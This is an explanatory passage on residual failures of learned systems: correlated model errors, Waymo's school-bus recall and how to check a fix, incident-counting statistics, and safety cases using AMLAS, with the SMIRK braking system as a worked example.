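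Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much the errors of more than 350 language models overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers and architectures. Better models may therefore be less useful as backups for each other than their individual scores suggest. The study covers all kinds of errors and does not show how many of the shared errors came from shortcuts.

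Retraining the same network from another random start may produce a backup that fails on somewhat different cases, but not if the cue is the best predictor in the training data. A backup is more likely to fail on different cases if it receives different information, such as a laboratory test when the main model uses an X-ray. Engineers can also remove the suspected cue from the backup's inputs, for example by cropping the markers out of its images. They should then measure how often both models fail on the conflicting cases, because that rate is hard to infer from their overlap on the average test set.

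### The school-bus recall

Drivers in Texas must stop and wait when a school bus has its red lights flashing. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to pass such buses. After media reports, the regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October, titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025, its software had long included features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. These features had been harmless until a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how a different part of the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road.

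Waymo noticed the first such event, on 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating an increased rate of such events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed software that no longer prioritises clearing the way over remaining stopped for a school bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the new software by the time Waymo filed. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions.

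Officials in Texas had also asked for an operating restriction. Waymo declined to suspend service in school districts because it believed the software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In January 2026, after another violation, Austin's school district repeated its request that the cars stay off the road on school-day mornings and afternoons, a condition that a car can recognise with only a clock and a calendar. By then the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

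The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the January violation. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

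In this case, the car had requested help from a person, and the person was wrong. The November software changed what a car does when it calculates it is blocking a bus, so the update may have worked as intended and still been irrelevant to this incident. A team checking a fix should therefore count all incidents with the same outcome and, separately, those with the cause the fix addressed.

On 6 November 2026, the regulator opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports from the filing that most of the incidents the regulator identified took place after 17 November 2025, but that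 the total is confidential. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the cause of the later incidents is undetermined and that finding it is one of the aims of the query. Nothing published so far shows that a learned shortcut was involved. The case is a useful example of checking a fix, whatever the cause.

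Most of the incidents the regulator cited came after the fix, which proves that incidents continued but not that the fix had no effect. The fix came about eight weeks after the first known event, and almost a year then passed before the regulator's query. If there had been 10 incidents in those eight weeks and 15 in 38 later school weeks, 60% would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by more than two-thirds. If the cars were also meeting more buses by then, the rate per encounter would have fallen even further. To tell whether the fix had an effect, the regulator needs the number of encounters as well as the number of incidents.

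Waymo's reply has the same gap. Schools close for the summer, so there were few school buses to pass in several of the months since March. A violation also leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues a ticket. And a period that starts just after the last citation is certain to begin without one. It is better evidence if it starts from some other event, such as the release of new software.

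### Counting incidents after a fix

Suppose that before a fix, cars had 20 incidents per 100,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, and that after it they complete 30,000 encounters without an incident. At the old rate, they would have had six incidents on average, and the probability of having none would be e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. At 95% confidence, the 3/n bound puts the new rate below 10 per 100,000, which is half the old rate.

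However, even if the true rate were 2 incidents per 100,000 encounters, there would be a 55% chance of seeing no incidents in 30,000 encounters. To support a claim that the fix removed at least 90% of incidents, the cars would need about 150,000 incident-free encounters.

A few incidents weaken the evidence quickly.

| Incidents in 30,000 encounters | Observed rate per 100,000 | Highest rate compatible with this at 95% confidence |
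|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 21.0 |

With two incidents, the observed rate is a third of the old one, but the test can no longer rule out that the fix had no effect.

These figures treat the old rate as known exactly. If it is an estimate from 20 incidents in 100,000 encounters, the comparison has to allow for chance in both periods. Let q be the new rate divided by the old one. The later period then has a share 30q/(100 + 30q) of the expected incidents, and the probability that all 20 fell in the earlier period is

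[100 ÷ (100 + 30q)]²⁰

This equals 5% when q is about 0.54, so the clean record is evidence that the rate has fallen to below 54% of its old value, a drop of roughly 46% or more.

Operators can also decide in advance what would count as failure. Suppose they expect the fix to bring the rate down to 2 per 100,000, and agree to restrict service if three or more incidents occur in the next 30,000 encounters. If the fix works as expected, they would restrict service needlessly about 2% of the time. A fix that had no effect would trigger the restriction 94% of the time, and one that only halved the rate would trigger it 58% of the time, so the rule is much better at detecting a complete failure than a partial one. The count has to restart whenever a new release could affect the behaviour, as the August 2025 release did.

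Engineers can test for a known shortcut without waiting for incidents. They can take a sample of recent X-rays, swap the markers as DeGrave and colleagues did, and compare the average change in log-odds with the change they measured when they released the repaired model. The test needs no confirmed diagnoses, so they can repeat it every week and after every update. If the change has grown, the model has started to rely on the marker again, and engineers may find this out before it leads to a wrong diagnosis. The test covers only the cues engineers know to swap, so they still have to investigate failures it does not explain.

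## Writing the safety argument for what remains

Even with estimates, exclusions and monitoring in place, someone has to argue that the remaining risk of using a system with a known weakness is acceptable, in a form that others can check. The usual form is a safety case, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes as a body of evidence with a defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular setting. The nuclear, rail and aerospace industries have long relied on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that leading AI developers now refer to them in their safety policies.

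### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. For the pneumonia detector, the broad claim might be that it gives a wrong diagnosis on at most 2% of frontal chest X-rays of adults at five named hospitals. Test results would support a narrower claim about its error rates, which were 90% on X-rays where the marker and the disease conflict and 0.5% on the others. An audit of patient records would support another, that such conflicts make up at most 1.5% of cases at these hospitals.

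The audit has to be large enough to support the claim. If it covers 1,000 X-rays and finds 10 conflicts, the true share of conflicts could still be as high as 1.7% at 95% confidence, which is too high. If it covers 2,000 and finds 20, the upper limit falls to 1.45%, which is low enough.

The argument is the reasoning that leads from the narrower claims to the top one. Here it is the weighted sum of error rates over the two groups. In a set of templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) add a side claim to justify each such step. For the detector, the side claim is that the error rate within each group is the same at the five hospitals as in the tests. This would be false if the detector also relied on an undiscovered second cue that varied between hospitals. Engineers often draw the whole structure as a tree, with the assumptions attached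 to the claims they affect.

Engineers can argue that an ordinary program does what its written specification requires. Nobody can specify in writing which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so for a learned component, labelled pictures serve as part of the specification. If the pictures contain a spurious correlation, the error is in the specification itself. Engineers also expect a learned component to fail sometimes, so the safety case has to state how often it fails and show that the rest of the system can handle those failures.

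### From a training cause to a hazard

Burton describes such a failure as a chain of causes. A shortcoming in the training data or the design leaves a weakness in the model. A triggering condition in the input exposes the weakness, and the model gives a wrong output. The output becomes dangerous only if nothing later in the system corrects it. For the detector, the chain starts with a hospital that marks the X-rays of its sick patients. The network learns to rely on the marker and then misses the disease in a patient whose X-ray has none. The patient is harmed if no doctor questions the result.

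Burton divides the evidence for a safety case into four categories:

1. Direct measurements of the failure rate, on tests that represent the operating domain.
2. Tests of particular weaknesses, such as whether errors cluster under certain conditions or follow from small changes to the input.
3. Evidence about measures that work during operation, such as plausibility checks or a comparison with another sensor. Engineers judge these by the share of the model's errors that they catch.
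4. Evidence about design measures, such as better training data, which engineers choose in response to what the other categories reveal.

In an example analysis of a pedestrian detector, Burton lists spurious correlations in the training data as a cause of false positives. The countermeasures are to change the training set and to check the output during operation.

The categories depend on each other. If conflicts make up 10% of cases, the pneumonia detector is wrong on 9.5% of all X-rays. To meet a limit of 2%, later checks would have to catch about 83% of its wrong answers on the conflicting cases. Engineers can't set that target without measuring the weakness, and they then need separate evidence that the checks meet it. Some errors are also harder to catch because they leave nothing in the output for a plausibility check to examine. A missed pedestrian is one example, whereas a false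 detection can be checked.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a procedure from the University of York for building a safety case while the model is under development. Each of its six stages produces one part of the argument from a ready-made pattern. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a car's stop-sign detector.

In the first stage, engineers set the scope by describing the car, its surroundings and the component's job, then derive safety requirements that would apply to any technology. The detector has to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector has to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. If the 95% is an average over all signs, a detector can meet it while never recognising one sign in 20, and shortcuts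 tend to produce this kind of concentrated failure.

In the second stage, engineers translate these requirements into terms that apply to a model. The example sets a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The model must reach this minimum under several levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign.

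The third stage covers the data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The example uses photographs from Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so someone has to remove signs that British roads don't have. Completeness means that every listed condition occurs with every class of sign. In the terms used for cows and camels, no group may be empty, so a safety case can deal with a known spurious correlation at this stage. The number of combinations to cover grows quickly. The levels in the example allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations of conditions, although some may never occur together. The completeness requirement doesn't protect against a cue that is missing from the list.

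In the fourth stage, the developers train candidate models, log their decisions and reasons, and test the candidates on held-out data. In the fifth, people who did not develop the model verify it on data the developers have never used, which should over-represent difficult cases. In the stop-sign example, the verifiers add more and more artificial fog until the model fails its requirement. They must then argue that real fog in the operating domain will stay below that level.

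The sixth stage covers deployment. The car's computer may need a compressed version of the network, so engineers repeat the verification tests on the actual hardware. They also plan how to monitor the model in use and what the system should do if an assumption fails. If they find a problem at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one. AMLAS is mainly for models trained on labelled data, so it does not yet cover language models trained on rewards.

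### What the standards and the AI Act require

A network that relies on a shortcut has not malfunctioned, so the car industry's main standard for electrical and electronic faults, ISO 26262, does not cover the problem. ISO 21448 covers it because it deals with hazards from a function that works as designed but is not good enough. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. The aim is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

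*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) outlines the process. Developers test the system in the known hazardous scenarios and modify it if the results are not good enough. They then look for unknown hazardous scenarios and estimate how likely the system is to encounter one in use. If the residual risk is small enough, they record it as acceptable. Otherwise, they modify the system again. Each organisation has to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

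ISO/PAS 8800 is a newer specification for AI in road vehicles. Its key deliverable is the safety case, according to *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025). The specification also describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim that no unreasonable risk remains.

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify known and foreseeable risks, take measures against them, and be able to judge the overall residual risk acceptable. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

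Whether a system counts as high-risk can depend on details that have little to do with its failure rate. Wolny and colleagues, writing before the amendment, discuss a safety component that uses AI to detect people near a machine. It is high-risk if the EU's machinery regulation requires a third-party assessment. For a model that no longer learns in use, that requirement may depend on whether an official European standard for the product exists yet. They also object that neither law includes an argument for why a product that meets its requirements would be safe, and suggest that a safety case could supply one.

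### SMIRK, a worked safety case

Borg and colleagues published a complete AMLAS safety case, with code and data, for the learned component of an emergency braking system called SMIRK. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and the researchers warn that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the detected object resembles the training data. The car brakes if the object passes that check and a simple check for physical plausibility.

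SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately simple, limited to speeds of up to 70 km/h on an empty country road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian. The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver could still brake, or it might brake for no reason, which the driver could not prevent.

All the images came from the simulator. Each of eight human figures crossed or walked along the road in 616 scenarios. The developers trained the networks on a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual and a businessman. They used two other figures for their own tests. Engineers from another company, who had not helped develop the model, ran the final verification on a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

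A simulated scene contains only what someone puts in it, so the network could have done well in training by treating any object on the road as a person. It could not tell people from geometric shapes until the researchers added images of cylinders, and even then it mistook some cones, spheres and pyramids for pedestrians.

SMIRK handles this residual failure with the second network, a detector of unfamiliar inputs. It compresses and then reconstructs the part of the image that contains the object. A large reconstruction error suggests that the object is unlike the training examples, so SMIRK rejects it. The table shows the verification results with and without this detector. A detection counts as correct if its outline overlaps enough with the true one.

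| Requirement | Limit | First network alone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector rejected every geometric shape, which brought false detections below the limit. It also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

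Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but their figures leave some doubt. The requirement, as worded, is that 99% of sequences must have no more than one miss, which gives the 1% limit in the last row. The paper's results use a 3% limit instead, and SMIRK's 2.3% meets only the 3% limit.

The misses are also very unevenly distributed. The detector added 2,762 of them, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 were images of the construction worker. He appears in roughly 30,700 images at that distance, a third of the total, so SMIRK missed him in about 8% of them. That is above the 7% limit, although the 3.2% average is well below it. Borg and colleagues broke their results down by type of pedestrian and singled out children as the most difficult group, but within 50 metres SMIRK missed the child in only 0.8% of images. A likely reason for the construction worker's higher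 miss rate is that none of the three figures in the training data wore work clothes.

Simulated drives gave better results. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK always began to brake at the first possible moment, and it also passed 25 slightly altered versions. Four of the original scenarios involved the construction worker, making eight drives with their altered versions. Eight successes are weak evidence, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% even if the drives are independent. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so one unfamiliar-looking frame could prevent it from braking at all.

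Recognising the pedestrian did not always prevent a collision. In one scenario, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. In another, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact.

AMLAS requires a log of known errors. SMIRK's log has no entry for the construction worker, but it lists three other weaknesses. The networks do worse on distant children and on partly hidden pedestrians, and they miss 22% of the partly hidden ones even with the detector switched on. The detector is also so unreliable at close range that SMIRK turns it off within 10 metres.

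The researchers acknowledge that the simulator offered little variety and gave every pedestrian the same radar signature. They also report that their industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability.

Paterson and colleagues cite other public cases that have used AMLAS. One applies the whole procedure to a wildfire alert system, and others cover software that recommends treatment for sepsis or helps diagnose prostate cancer. In 2025, Wolny and colleagues found no detailed example for AI in industrial machinery.

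### Claims that evidence can support

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several types of claim, including that a system is safe only under specific constraints and that it is safe because its design restricts what it can do. Both types suit a residual failure because neither requires the model to be right every time. The table gives examples for the pneumonia detector.

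| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| At the five hospitals, at most 2% of diagnoses are wrong | Error rates for each group and an audit of the share of conflicts | A later audit finds that conflicts have become more common |
| The detector never receives X-rays from clinics known to produce conflicts | Software settings and transfer records | Conflicts begin to arrive from a clinic that is not on the list |
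| No patient goes home on the detector's answer alone | Access rights and records of who approved each result | The records show that doctors approve results without opening the image |

The limit on harm in the last claim does not depend on what the network has learned. A speed limiter can provide the same kind of limit for a vehicle. At 10 km/h, a delivery robot has one forty-ninth of the kinetic energy it would have at 70 km/h, whatever its camera system detects. Engineers can support such a claim with conventional tests of the limiter.

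A low failure rate may not be enough. In many fields, developers must also show that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If a team rejected a repair as too costly, it can cite the figures behind that decision as evidence.

Other claims, such as that the detector has learned to recognise pneumonia itself, go beyond what the evidence can support. Swapping markers can show that the detector no longer responds to them, but it may now rely on the scanner or the patient's posture. The team could instead claim that swapping the marker changes the log-odds by less than a stated amount, and name the other cues it has tested.

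A clean test record also can't support a claim about new conditions, such as a new hospital, because the bound from a test holds only for its mix of cases. Similarly, the SMIRK researchers describe needless braking as braking for something like an animal or a traffic cone, but they tested for it only with simple geometric solids, so the results support only the claim that SMIRK does not brake for those solids. The safety case has to rule out animals by assumption, as SMIRK's does by leaving them to another system in the car.

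### Recording an unresolved doubt

A defeater is a reason a claim might not hold. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. They add defeaters to the argument explicitly, then either answer them with further claims and evidence or count them as remaining doubt.

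*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) offers a scheme for grading the doubts that remain in a safety argument. A doubt can concern the context of a claim, the evidence for it or the inference drawn from that evidence. It is mild if assessors have enough information to judge precisely, severe if they can judge only partially or imprecisely, and amounts to ignorance if they can't judge at all. The paper applies this scheme to a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Evidence that such a detector works is hard to trust because unfamiliar inputs are rare and nobody can define exactly which inputs are unfamiliar.

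An entry for SMIRK's construction worker could read as follows:

- Claim: SMIRK recognises pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance.
- Rebutting defeater: it missed the construction worker in about 8% of images, above the limit of 7%.
- Undercutting defeater: a single simulated figure represents all construction workers.
- Severity: mild for this figure, because the images are numerous, but severe for construction workers in general.
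- Ways to resolve it: add figures in work clothes to the detector's training data, then repeat the verification with figures that nobody has used before.
- Until then: withdraw the claim, or restrict it to the kinds of clothing that passed.

The last line matters because the top claim may depend on this one. If SMIRK's operating domain includes construction workers, the team can't restrict this claim and still keep the top claim. It would have to repair the detector or show that drivers will brake when SMIRK does not.

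An assumption may also stop being true after release, or an incident may reveal a triggering condition that nobody had listed. The team then has to restrict or withdraw the system until they can rebuild the safety argument.

### Objections to safety cases

The most common objection to safety cases is that people arguing that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, which collects expert opinions on advanced AI, reports concerns about motivated reasoning and false assurance. Sceptics also expect safety cases to cost a lot and have little effect on irresponsible companies. Supporters reply that writing a safety case forces researchers to state their assumptions and consider rare failures that standard tests might miss.

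One remedy is a counter-case, in which someone tries to refute the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend this to find sources of doubt, and they held workshops with outside experts to look for defeaters in their own templates. Independent review can also help, but it has limits. In SMIRK's case, the independent engineers concluded that the system met every requirement, even though their own results contained the figures for the construction worker. Readers can check that conclusion because the researchers published those figures, which a safety case reporting only averages would have left out.

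A second objection is false precision. If each of the six AMLAS stages produces an argument that is 95% likely to be sound, and flaws in the arguments are independent, the probability that all six are sound is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. But nobody can measure the 95%, so the 74% is no more reliable than that guess. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* raises the same problem with methods that calculate a single confidence score for a whole argument.

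The paper recommends combining numbers with qualitative reasoning. A confidence interval for SMIRK's miss rate would be very narrow, because the verification used more than 200,000 images, but it would not reflect the doubt about whether three simulated figures can represent real pedestrians. An assessor has to judge that from knowing how the data were produced, and the safety case should record the judgement next to the interval.

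Wolny and colleagues cite work by Kläs and others, who found that AMLAS's claims about what is "sufficient" depend on one another. For example, whether the training data are sufficient depends on the model, because a pretrained network may need fewer rare examples than one that starts from random weights. The claims therefore can't always be checked one at a time, even though that is much of the reason for dividing them.

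Wolny and colleagues favour safety cases but accept that the "empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak". They add that this is true of many software engineering methods, because convincing experiments would be laborious and expensive. The argument for using safety cases rests mainly on long experience in other industries and on the lack of detailed standards for AI.

### The whole system

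Even a sound argument about a model covers only part of the risk. The "BIG" in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.

A balanced argument covers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. For instance, SMIRK's average miss rate is within its limit, but construction workers would bear much more of the risk than other pedestrians. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and a better estimate of the average will not help them decide.

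An integrated safety argument connects the technical evidence to the people and organisations around the model. SMIRK's hazard analysis relies on the driver to brake when the system misses someone, so a full case would need evidence that drivers still watch the road once they have automatic braking. In Waymo's school-bus case in Austin, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, which an argument about software alone would not have covered.

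A grounded argument follows established safety practice, including putting more effort into riskier systems. The University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* (2025) presents the approach as a way to bring together the whole safety argument. AMLAS can supply the part about the learned component.

The prostate cancer software mentioned by Paterson and colleagues shows why the wider argument must remain open to revision after release. During deployment, users encountered a hazard that the designers had not identified. The software could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the diseased tissue on its map. A test that counted only right and wrong classifications would have counted this as a success. Because of the discovery, the team re-examined its original hazard analysis, which in AMLAS means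 returning to the first stage.
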